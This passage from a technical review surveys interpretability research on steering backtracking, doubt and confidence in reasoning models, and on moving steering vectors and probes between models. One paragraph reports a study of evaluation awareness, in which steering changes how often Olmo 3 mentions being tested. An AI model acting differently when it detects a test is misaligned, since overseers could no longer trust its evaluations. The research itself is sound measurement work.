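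These results are a good example of recipe transfer, and they extend it to Olmo 3, whose base comes from neither Qwen nor Llama. Cheng and colleagues extracted directions separately for each model and did not transfer vectors between models. The models' reasoning styles are also less independent than their weights. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million traces written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. That version therefore shares a teacher with each of the other two models.

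### Where the distilled model differs

To see whether the directions track the models' own decisions, Cheng and colleagues also recorded activations without steering. At each test proposal, they measured the activation's component along each direction and correlated it with what the model did next. The highest possible correlation with commitment is 0.87.

| Correlation | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill-Qwen |
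|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence component and commitment | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Confidence component and probability of a backtracking word | −0.68 | −0.60 | −0.46 |
| Commitment component and commitment | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Stated confidence and commitment | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the component along the confidence direction predicts stopping better than the confidence the model states when asked. The difference is largest in traces with wrong answers, where stated confidence is almost unrelated to stopping but the component's correlations with stopping are 0.36 and 0.58. In the distilled model, the component is unrelated to stopping, even though steering along the same direction works about as well as in the other two models.

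The zero is odd because the component tracks the probability of a backtracking word in the distilled model, and such words are common after earlier proposals and rare after final ones. Both the zero and the tracking could occur if the component averaged, say, 1 at earlier proposals followed by "Wait", 2 at final proposals, and 3 at earlier proposals followed by something else. If the two groups of earlier proposals were equally large, their combined average would be 2, the same as for final proposals. The component would then be unrelated to stopping but would still separate "Wait" from everything else. In the distilled model, something other than a backtracking word follows 38% of earlier proposals, so that group is large enough to matter. Publishing the average component for each group would show whether this explanation is right.

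### Is reinforcement learning the reason?

Cheng and colleagues note that only the two models trained with reinforcement learning show the correlation, and they suggest testing whether this kind of training strengthens the link between confidence and commitment. The idea is reasonable because reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so a model could earn more reward by continuing when its internal confidence is low and stopping when it is high. Fine-tuning on another model's traces only teaches a model to predict where the other model stopped.

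But three models are too few to establish this. If one model differed from the other two for some unrelated reason, there was a one-in-three chance that it would be the distilled one. The distilled model also has an older base model than the others, and its training data differs in amount and source. Olmo 3 also went through preference tuning, a stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

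The directions also came from different benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues used the direction that steered best in each model, which came from AIME 2026 for Olmo 3 and Qwen3 but from GSM8K, a much easier benchmark, for the distilled model. Directions from different benchmarks are similar, but even a cosine of 0.85 means an angle of 32 degrees, which could affect a correlation. The distilled model's AIME direction also steered well, raising the probability of a backtracking word by 34 percentage points, so repeating the measurement with it would be an easy check.

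I think the figures for stated confidence are the hardest to square with the reinforcement learning account. Cheng and colleagues also correlated stated confidence with stopping within individual traces. Across their full set, the correlation was 0.20 in Olmo 3, 0.27 in Qwen3 and 0.25 in the distilled model. In traces with correct answers, it was highest in the distilled model, at 0.33. So the distilled model does tend to state more confidence when it stops, but it lacks a link between stopping and one particular direction, measured at one layer.

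*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) better isolates the effects of training and finds that its effects on confidence are mixed. The researchers trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same problems, one by fine-tuning on a distilled model's traces and another by reinforcement learning. They measured confidence by how sharply the next-token probabilities concentrate on a few options. For each problem, they took a majority vote among only the 10% of answers with the most confident traces. This raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% in the reinforcement learning version but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% in the fine-tuned version.

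That result favours reinforcement learning, but the fine-tuned version's confidence was more useful for abandoning bad traces early. In the reinforcement learning version, confidence became informative only after the model had settled on an approach. Li and colleagues studied output probabilities and correctness, not internal directions or the decision to stop, so their results support only the general idea that the training method affects when confidence becomes informative.

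### Olmo 3 at different stages of training

Olmo 3's released checkpoints are well suited to the test that Cheng and colleagues propose. Ettinger and colleagues also trained an RL-Zero family by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. No published study appears to have steered backtracking across these checkpoints, but two have steered other properties.

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) steered Olmo 3 7B toward and away from honesty by training an adapter, a small add-on that modifies the model's weights, instead of taking a difference of means. Clark scored the method on moral dilemmas, rewarding answers that changed in the intended direction and penalising wrong or unrelated changes. The score was 0 in the base model, 4.2 after fine-tuning, 1.2 after preference tuning and 6.4 after reinforcement learning. These differences are small, so they are only weak evidence that reinforcement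 learning makes a model easier to steer. Clark reports that scores typically vary by 5 to 7 points with the random seed, and the same method scored 31.2 in a small Gemma model.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a method closer to the ones in this field. They computed a difference of means between prompts that present a task as a test and prompts that present it as ordinary use, then steered Olmo 3 to see how often it mentions being tested. After fine-tuning, the direction hardly moved. Its cosine between any two later stages was at least 0.998, compared with 0.72 between the 7B base model and the later stages, and 0.83 at 32B. (The 0.72 also puts in perspective the 0.74 that Ward and colleagues found between backtracking vectors in base and distilled Llama. A cosine of that size may be ordinary for a base model and its descendant.)

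The effect of steering did change across stages. In the 7B model, it grew at every stage. In the 32B model, it was strongest in the base model, weaker after fine-tuning and preference tuning, and stronger again after reinforcement learning. A direction can therefore stay almost fixed while the model's response to it changes. For confidence and commitment, one would have to repeat the steering and the unsteered correlations at each stage, not just compare directions.

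Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, followed the word "wait" itself through the checkpoints, without steering. They counted its uses per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500 problems:

| Olmo 3 checkpoint | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 7B, after pretraining | 0.04 |
| 7B, after mid-training | 4.0 |
| 7B base model, after the last stage of base training | 4.9 |
| 7B RL-Zero, trained on mathematics | 12.7 |
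| 7B Think, before and after reinforcement learning | 3.9 → 4.5 |
| 32B Think (version 3.1), before and after reinforcement learning | 4.5 → 4.2 |

The word "wait" first appears in mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. Reinforcement learning then multiplied its frequency when applied directly to the base model, but barely changed it when applied after fine-tuning. The increase depends on the training recipe, since "wait" became slightly less common when Kou and colleagues ran their own version of reinforcement learning from the same base model.

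They also tested whether such words respond to mistakes. They gave each model the start of a solution, either correct or with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether a word like "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate without an error)

where z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so that d′ is zero if errors make no difference. In the RL-Zero model, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09. For "wait" alone, the rate after an error went from 47% to 74%, and the rate after correct steps from 20% to 25%. In the Think models, reinforcement learning had much less effect: d′ went from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7B and from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32B.

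The 32B figures come from a version of the model that Cheng and colleagues studied, with a longer run of reinforcement learning. In that version, reinforcement learning didn't change how often the model writes "wait" or how well such words track inserted errors. It could still have strengthened the link between confidence and stopping, which neither measure captures, but there is no sign of it in the model's words.

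A steering vector may fail to induce backtracking in base Llama only because "Wait" is so improbable there. Base Olmo 3 avoids this problem because it already writes "wait" about five times per 1,000 tokens. A steering study could also compare the Olmo 3 checkpoints just before and after mid-training to see whether a direction that induces backtracking appears along with the word.

Such a study would need a careful measure of backtracking. In a blind check of 60 sentences from the base and RL-Zero models, the estimated share of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% based on human experts' labels. The share also rose based on one judge model's labels, but it fell from 26.0% to 12.9% based on another judge model's labels of the same sentences.

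## Carrying a direction from one model into another

Cheng and colleagues extracted a separate confidence direction in each model, which does not test whether a vector from one model works in another. Ward and colleagues could add base Llama's vector directly to its distilled descendant, but unrelated models do not share axes, so a vector must first be translated from one model's axes to the other's.

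### Fitting the map

A fitted map translates the vector by predicting one model's activations from the other's on the same text. Suppose model A has two numbers per token and model B has three, and the text gives these pairs:

| Point in the text | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (3, 0, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |

Raising A's first number by 1 changes B's activation by (2, 0, 1), and raising A's second number by 1 changes it by (0, 1, 1). The map is therefore

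(x, y) → (1 + 2x, y, 2 + x + y)

Adding the steering vector u = (3, 4) to A's activations changes the prediction for B by 3 × (2, 0, 1) + 4 × (0, 1, 1) = (6, 4, 7). The constant part of the map, (1, 0, 2), cancels. Dividing (6, 4, 7) by its length of about 10 gives the unit direction (0.60, 0.40, 0.70). If B's activations have a length of about 20, steering at a quarter of that length means adding about (3, 2, 3.5).

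Real activations have thousands of numbers and never fit a linear map exactly. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the map M so that it fits less noise:

minimise Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + penalty × ‖M‖²

The maps that Sadeghi and Becker fitted between three models explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A vector carried into a second model can therefore lose some of its effect because the map is poor, even if that model has a good counterpart to the vector.

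One also has to choose a layer in B. Vitenko uses the same relative depth as in A, about 70%. In Qwen3-8B, layers 22 to 30 worked about equally well, while layer 18 was too weak. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used a small network to learn which layers correspond, in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Across 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each layer of the target corresponded to a band of neighbouring layers in the source. The bands roughly followed relative depth, but using only one source layer per target layer made the alignment worse.

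There is no guarantee that a good linear map exists. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that it does when two models share a tokenizer (the scheme that splits text into tokens) and the same training data. In their account, both models represent a text x with the same underlying features f(x), but each compresses them into its own space:

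h_A = P_A f(x) + b_A and h_B = P_B f(x) + b_B

If one can recover f(x) from h_A, multiplying it by P_B gives h_B up to a constant, and the whole operation is linear. A small model may not keep enough information to recover every feature, and the map cannot transfer features that can't be recovered.

Bello and colleagues tested this between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. A vector controlling refusal of harmful requests worked about as well after transfer as one extracted in the receiving model, whether it moved from the smaller model to the larger or the reverse, although they rated only 15 responses at each steering strength. Their formula also adds the map's constant to the steering vector, which would give (7, 4, 9) instead of (6, 4, 7) in the toy example. That constant should cancel, so including it shifts every transferred vector in the same irrelevant direction. They note that concurrent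 work had mixed or negative results with such maps, and they leave open whether vectors transfer between families, mainly because the tokenizers differ.

### Why a probe needs a different rule

A direction can also serve as a probe, which scores an activation for a property without changing the activation. The score is the dot product of the probe and the activation. Steering vectors and probes lie in the same space, but they need different rules for translation into another model.

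Suppose model B is identical to model A except that it stores the first number at ten times the size, so (x, y) in A becomes (10x, y) in B. Adding (10, 1) in B then has the same effect as adding (1, 1) in A. But a probe (1, 1) in A computes x + y, and the probe that computes the same score in B is (0.1, 1), because the first number is already ten times as large. If the probe were converted to (10, 1) like a steering vector, it would compute 100x + y, and y would barely affect the score.

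In general, a steering vector v goes forward through the map from A to B, while a probe w needs the reverse map, from B to A:

v_B = M(A→B) v_A

w_B = M(B→A)ᵀ w_A

The second rule comes from using B's activation to predict A's and then applying A's probe to the prediction. The two rules give the same result if the models differ only by a rotation, but not if one model stretches some axes more than others.

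Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on all six ordered pairs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. The table shows the effect of each transferred steering vector as a share of the effect of the receiving model's own vector:

| From → to | Truthfulness, steering rule | Truthfulness, probe rule | Sentiment, steering rule | Sentiment, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
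| Llama → Gemma | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.62 | −0.13 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

For steering vectors, the steering rule did better than the probe rule in every case, and vectors from Gemma had almost no effect under the probe rule. Using the steering rule for probes was just as damaging. Probes carried into Gemma this way performed near chance, while the probe rule preserved 86% to 91% of their above-chance performance.

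With the correct rules, probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance across all pairs. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this was a larger share than steering vectors kept of their effect. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that probes tend to transfer more reliably, though nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by their preset criteria. The probe scores are also close to their maximum, which hides some of the loss. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering vectors in nine comparisons.

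Even inside the receiving model, cosine similarity was a misleading measure of whether a direction had transferred successfully. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, but produced about 70% of its effect.

Researchers need the steering rule to test whether a transferred direction causes backtracking, and the probe rule to test whether the receiving model's activations move along a comparable direction before it backtracks without steering.

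### How VERS builds a direction against doubt

Vitenko's VERS applies fitted maps to doubt, which is much closer to backtracking. It builds a direction against doubt in Qwen3-1.7B and uses the maps to move it into three larger Qwen3 models.

To get the direction, Vitenko trained a natural language autoencoder instead of taking a difference of means. The autoencoder consists of two models. The first reads an activation from layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B and writes a description of it, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description.

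Vitenko then took a single correct trace on a competition geometry problem and found 35 paragraph breaks that came just before an expression of doubt. At one of them, the model has calculated an area of 624 where the problem gives 288, and the next paragraph begins "Wait, that's a problem." The description of the activation ends by predicting a sentence such as "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?" Vitenko replaced this prediction with one in which the solution simply continues, with a sentence beginning "Therefore". The second model turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them is the change that the edit asks for:

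δᵢ = R(edited description i) − R(original description i)

R is the model that reconstructs activations. The direction N is the average of the 35 differences, each rescaled to length one, and the average is then rescaled too. During generation, VERS adds N at every paragraph break in the trace after the first 256 tokens:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation itself.

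Using more traces hardly changed the direction, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.999 between versions. Rewording the replacement changed it more, as five paraphrases gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.754. Vitenko did not try building the direction from handwritten texts alone, so how much the descriptions contribute is unclear. The autoencoder also reconstructs reasoning poorly, recovering about 30% of the variance in activations from reasoning traces, compared with 63% for web pages and chats.

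N does more than remove doubt. In an early test, N and a difference-of-means vector each removed about 90% of doubt paragraphs, but N shortened the median trace by 55%, compared with 27% for the difference-of-means vector. This may be because the replacement text includes instructions to move on to a calculation as well as not to doubt.

In Qwen3-1.7B, VERS cut tokens by 45.8% on the full GSM8K test and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. On MATH-500, it cut them by 31.3% and lost 3.1 points. Telling the model to solve problems concisely cut tokens by 34.9% on GSM8K and 23.9% on MATH-500, with losses of 0.1 and 1.8 points. VERS is therefore more useful as a test of transfer than as a way of saving tokens.

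### Moving the direction into larger models

All Qwen3 models share a tokenizer, so Vitenko could record activations from two models at exactly the same tokens. Each map uses about 46,700 positions in web documents and in reasoning traces from both models. The mapped direction reduced tokens on 400 MATH problems at every size:

| Model | Layer | Strength α | Unsteered accuracy | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
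|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | 20 of 28 | 1.00 | 90.2% | 30.2% | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 of 36 | 0.75 | 97.8% | 31.9% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34 of 48 | 0.75 | 99.0% | 30.2% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 67 of 94 | 1.50 | 99.2% | 35.1% | −0.8 |

Doubt paragraphs fell by 88% to 92%. The savings are similar partly because Vitenko chose each larger model's strength to bring its saving on development questions as close as possible to the 1.7B model's. Vitenko also excluded strengths that lowered accuracy by more than a point or more than doubled the share of responses reaching the token limit. The 235B model needed twice the relative strength of the 8B and 30B models, and at α = 2 it reached the token limit in 39% of responses.

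The controls test whether the saving comes from N or from the map. The table shows the percentage of tokens saved, with negative numbers for longer output:

| Direction added | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N from the 1.7B model, mapped | 31.9 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| Difference of means from the larger model itself | 26.7 | 25.9 | Not run |
| Difference of means from the 1.7B model, mapped | 22.0 | 30.6 (development questions) | Not run |
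| Random direction from the 1.7B model, mapped | −6.6 | −7.2 | −3.5 (development questions) |

The random directions show that neither the map nor a push of this size shortens traces by itself. On the same development questions, the mapped difference of means saved 30.6% in the 30B model, while N saved 42.4% and lost less accuracy.

The first two rows use different recipes, so they aren't evidence that a transferred vector can beat a native one. The two difference-of-means rows give a fairer measure of how much of the effect is lost in transfer. In Qwen3-8B, the mapped vector saved 22.0% and the native one 26.7%, so the mapped vector kept about 82% of the effect.

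Vitenko also rebuilt N from the larger models' own activations. The rebuilt directions had cosines of about 0.95 with the mapped ones, and in the 8B model both versions saved 49.1% on development questions. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the rebuilt version uses the 1.7B model's autoencoder, the same replacement text and the same map back into the larger model, which made the two directions likely to be similar.

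The text used to fit the map matters too. Suppose a map correctly predicts B's average activation both before doubt and before ordinary paragraphs. Then it sends A's difference of means to

M(mean_A(ordinary) − mean_A(doubt)) = mean_B(ordinary) − mean_B(doubt)

which is B's own difference of means on the same text. Vitenko's maps learned from reasoning traces full of doubt, so they may come close to this. Moving a difference-of-means vector through such a map would then be almost the same as rerunning the recipe in B. Steering still shows that B responds to the vector, but the transfer adds less evidence of a shared mechanism than it would with a map fitted only to neutral text.

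Vitenko also tested the direction without steering, by running the 1.7B model and a larger one on the same text and comparing how likely each was to express doubt after about 964 paragraph breaks. The difference in probability correlated with the difference in the models' activations along N, at 0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B model. This test maps the larger model's activations back into the smaller model's space, as the probe rule requires. The direction therefore carries some information about what the larger models do without steering, though not much in the 30B model.

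### Hard problems and the switch to Chinese

The larger models solve almost all the MATH problems, which leaves little room to detect damage. Vitenko therefore also tested 128 competition problems:

| Model | Unsteered accuracy | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.7% | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.6% | 11.6% | −5.4 |
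| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83.4% | 22.5% | −5.6 |

Accuracy fell at every size, and larger models did not reliably lose less. Halving the steering strength hardly helped the 1.7B model, which still lost 5.6 points. On MATH-500, the same model lost no accuracy on the easiest problems but 8.2 points on the hardest.

Vitenko tested whether steering could spare useful doubts by building separate directions from doubts that led to a wrong answer being fixed and doubts that confirmed a right one. The directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, so choosing better examples did not produce a more selective direction. A probe could predict useful doubts with an AUROC of 0.84, but switching off the steering when the probe fired did not preserve more accuracy than switching it off at random. Useful doubts follow only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks, so even a good probe produces mostly false positives.

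At full strength, the 1.7B model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses to the competition problems. The doubt count misses checks written in Chinese, so it may overstate how much doubt the steering removed. The drop in tokens does not depend on this count, but it cannot show whether the model checked its work less or just wrote less about everything.

### Trying to add doubt

A direction for doubt should also work in reverse, so Vitenko tried two ways of making the 1.7B model doubt more. One was to subtract N. The other was to build a new direction, P, from the same 35 places, using a prediction that the model would write "Wait, let me double-check that" as the replacement text. Without steering, the model wrote between 27 and 29 doubt paragraphs per response.

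| Strength α | Subtracting N: extra doubt paragraphs | Subtracting N: extra length | Adding P: extra doubt paragraphs | Adding P: extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +24.5 | 35% | +0.2 | 3% |
| 0.5 | +50.9 | 73% | +1.3 | 10% |
| 1.0 | +194.6 | 230% | −1.1 | 15% |

Subtracting N nearly doubled the number of doubt paragraphs at the lowest strength, with no clear change in accuracy. At full strength, 55% of responses ran to the token limit. Adding P made responses somewhat longer, but none of its effects on doubt were distinguishable from zero.

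P probably failed because of the places it was built from. All 35 were already just before an expression of doubt, so an edit meant to add doubt had little to change. When Vitenko applied single doubt edits before ordinary paragraphs, the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt rose from 8.8% to 35.1%, so a version of P built from ordinary paragraph breaks might work. P is also nearly orthogonal to N, with a cosine of 0.022, so "more doubt" and "less doubt" were not opposite ends of one direction.

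These tests used only the 1.7B model, so the evidence that the direction transfers to larger models covers only suppressing doubt. Nobody has shown that the mapped direction can increase doubt.

### Swapping vectors without a map

Variants of one model can exchange vectors without any map if later training has left their axes mostly in place. Sinii and colleagues swapped their trained vectors among the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, and between base and instruction-tuned Llama. The table shows the raw scores behind their relative ones, as average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

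| Receiving model | No vectors | Base model's vectors | Instruct model's vectors | Math model's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 | 22.7 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.5 | 16.1 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 42.8 |
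| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 9.2 | 3.2 | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, base model's prompt format | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its own prompt format | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | None |

Most swaps helped, but usually much less than the receiving model's own vectors. The mathematics model's vectors had a relative score of −0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they lowered accuracy by only one point. The score looks large because the model's own vectors raised accuracy by only three points. The mathematics model's vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 18 points, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's vectors barely helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

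The Llama results depend heavily on the prompt format. The base model's vectors raised the instruction-tuned model's score by almost 14 points when both models used the base model's format, but had no effect when the instruction-tuned model used its own. The vectors may have worked partly by helping the model handle an unfamiliar format, which fits the earlier finding that some of them work mainly by making a good first word more likely.

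The same problem could affect a backtracking vector, so anyone who moves one between models should try more than one prompt format before concluding that it works or fails.

### Between families

None of these transfer results involves moving a backtracking vector from one model family to another, such as from Llama to Qwen. VERS tests transfer only within Qwen3, which is close to the best case for a linear map. The Qwen3 models share a tokenizer, and the direction may have transferred so well partly because the 1.7B model learned how to express doubt from larger Qwen3 models.

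Different tokenizers make transfer between families harder but not impossible. Sadeghi and Becker avoid the problem by recording one activation per text, at the last token, when both models have processed the same text. A backtracking study could record activations at paragraph breaks for the same reason. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B would be good models to start with, because Venhoff and colleagues found working backtracking vectors in both.

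I would fit one map to neutral text and another to text that includes reasoning traces. If the Llama vector, sent through the neutral map, raised and lowered real backtracking in Qwen better than random vectors and a deduction vector sent through the same map, that would be stronger evidence of a shared representation than any result within Qwen3. If only the map fitted with reasoning traces worked, the transfer might depend on examples of backtracking in both models. Even if the transfer succeeded, the DeepSeek traces that both models trained on could explain it, so I would next try one of these distills with an Open-Reasoner-Zero model, which never trained on such traces.

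## The full DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

The distilled models learned to backtrack from DeepSeek-R1, so it is an obvious place to look for a similar direction. OpenAI's gpt-oss would be a more independent test because it has no known link to the other models' weights or traces. No published study appears to have both raised and lowered backtracking by steering along a direction in either model. Researchers have read related signals from both and shortened gpt-oss-20b's traces by suppressing reflection, but they did not count how often it backtracked.

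### Goodfire's features in the full R1

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two sparse autoencoders, the first for the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, trained one on its own reasoning dataset and the other on mathematics. Both appear to use activations from layer 37 of R1's 61 layers, judging by the release's name, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*.

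Goodfire reports that the features capture behaviours central to reasoning, including backtracking. It also published the passages that activate each feature most strongly, so outside researchers can examine them without running such a large model. But a feature that is active during backtracking does not necessarily cause it, and Goodfire's two steering examples use other features. Amplifying a "Division" feature made R1 swap the operation in "What is 1024 times 2?", and amplifying an "Answer Quickly" feature shortened its thinking about the meaning of life. The second is closer to suppressing reflection, but it is a single prompt. Galichin and colleagues instead steered the Llama distill with features for uncertainty and reflection and measured the effect on whole benchmarks.

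Steering R1 differed from steering ordinary models in two ways. First, Goodfire usually steers from the first token of a response, but this failed in R1 until the model had written an opening like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening almost as part of the prompt. Someone who steered R1 only at the start of its trace could wrongly conclude that a direction has no effect. Methods that steer at paragraph breaks or after a proposed answer mostly avoid this problem.

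The other difference appeared at high steering strengths. In an ordinary model, strengthening a feature makes the output increasingly fixated on it until the text becomes incoherent. With some features, R1 instead returned to its original behaviour, and its text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire hypothesizes that the model detects its own confusion and corrects course, and that training for reasoning encourages this, but the company had not studied the effect systematically. Training for reasoning can't be necessary for every such recovery, since McKenzie and colleagues saw an ordinary Llama chat model return to the topic after steering had pushed it away.

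This would complicate a backtracking experiment in R1. If the model reacts to a disturbance by reconsidering, a strong push along almost any direction could add backtracking, and a push meant to suppress backtracking could partly undo its own effect. Testing only one strength could easily miss a direction that works or give a false positive.

### Confidence and changes of mind

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined whether backtracking coincides with a real change in the answer the model expects to give. It studied R1-0528, an updated version of the full R1, and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions. Its probes average the activations across the trace so far, using learned weights for each token, and predict the model's final choice of A, B, C or D. Linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance.

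On MMLU, a set of mostly factual questions, the probes could often predict the final answer long before the text revealed it. For example, R1's probe was over 90% confident from the start on a question about the term "New World Order", yet the model went through all four options three times. On another question, about the output of a line of Python, R1's text first leaned toward an answer based on Python 2, then switched to Python 3, which the question specified. The probe's prediction changed along with the text.

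To see which pattern is typical, Boppana and colleagues had a judge model label three kinds of "inflection point" in R1's MMLU traces: backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations. They called a trace highly confident if the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout, as it did in 215 of 522 traces.

| Inflection points per 1,000 steps | Highly confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
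| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 |
| Realization | 4 | 9 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 45 |

Boppana and colleagues write that inflection points occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief, but the table supports a weaker claim. If all the traces were equally long, about 24% of the inflection points would occur in the highly confident traces. The rounded figures for backtracking alone are too small to give a reliable ratio.

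A link between confidence and inflection points across whole traces could also come from difficulty, since a hard question may independently lower confidence and prompt more reconsideration. Timing within a trace is more informative. Boppana and colleagues defined a belief shift as a 20% change in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next, and looked for inflection points within ten steps of a shift. In R1, reconsiderations on MMLU were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, inflection points seemed to come before the shifts instead. Changing the window or the threshold changed the results substantially, and Boppana and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent relationship.

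If the reversed order in gpt-oss is real, the model's written checks may change its confidence more than its confidence triggers the checks. Steering along a confidence direction might then affect backtracking less in gpt-oss than in the three models that Cheng and colleagues steered.

Probes alone can't settle this, because the information they detect may not affect whether the model backtracks. Boppana and colleagues used the probes to end traces early, which saved 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of its accuracy. But cutting off a trace does not show what would have made the model continue. Steering is stronger evidence because it changes the signal and lets the model generate the rest of the trace.

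### Steering reflection in gpt-oss-20b

The most direct evidence in gpt-oss comes from CREST, the attention-head method that Zhang and colleagues recalibrated for gpt-oss-20b. It shortened the average trace across all 120 AIME problems by about 12% (my calculation from their figures). Accuracy on the 30 problems from 2025 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more correct answers.

This shows that a method for shortening traces transfers to another company's model, but Zhang and colleagues reported only length and accuracy, so it is unclear whether gpt-oss backtracked less. Their evidence for steering in both directions comes from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On one problem, that model took 17 steps without steering, 12 with reflection suppressed and 45 with it amplified. Steering the heads that carried the least information about reflection barely changed the number of steps. Running the same control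 on gpt-oss-20b would help show whether its traces got shorter because reflection was suppressed or because steering disturbed the model.

Any count of backtracking in gpt-oss also has to account for the model's output format. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b puts its reasoning in a separate "analysis" channel instead of between thinking tags, and that it did so in all 1,000 responses even with reasoning switched off. The researchers' scoring script at first ran the reasoning and the answer together, and it could not parse 95 answers to logic problems. A script that searches for "Wait" between thinking tags could return zero even if the model backtracks often.

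Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, probed three models, including gpt-oss-20b, for the decision to call an external tool such as a search engine. They then steered Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B but left out gpt-oss-20b because, they said, a mixture-of-experts model needs a different steering technique. CREST's results suggest that such models can be steered. In the two steered models, pushing the decision in either direction usually lengthened the reasoning trace. Longer reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a backtracking direction, since a vector for an unrelated decision can also cause it.

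### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) steered gpt-oss-20b, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B on six behaviours other than backtracking. They distinguish features that detect a behaviour in text the model has already written from features that predict a future behaviour. The same distinction applies to vectors extracted from backtracking passages.

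To measure what is still to come, they cut a response after each sentence, let the model finish it several times, and counted:

future probability = continuations that show the behaviour / all continuations

If a model complies with a harmful request in seven of ten continuations, the probability of compliance at that point is 0.7, even if the text so far contains no sign of it. Small differences in wording can change this probability. For one prompt, R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied 70% of the time after opening with "Okay, so I need to" but 40% after "Alright, so I need to".

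Kortukov and colleagues then trained two linear probes. They trained the first to predict the future probability from activations at the end of every sentence, and the second only on final answers, where the behaviour had already happened or not. Across the models and behaviours, the first probe was right 64% to 91% of the time about whether the behaviour was more likely than not. The second was much worse during the reasoning, though the gap narrowed toward the end of the trace and closed in the final answer.

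For backtracking, a detection feature would respond to "Wait, let me check that" after the model writes it, while a prediction feature would respond earlier, at a point from which the model often goes on to check. The two can move in opposite directions, because just after a check the text contains strong evidence of backtracking but another check may be unlikely. A vector averaged over backtracking passages could therefore partly signal to later layers that a check has happened, without necessarily prompting a new one.

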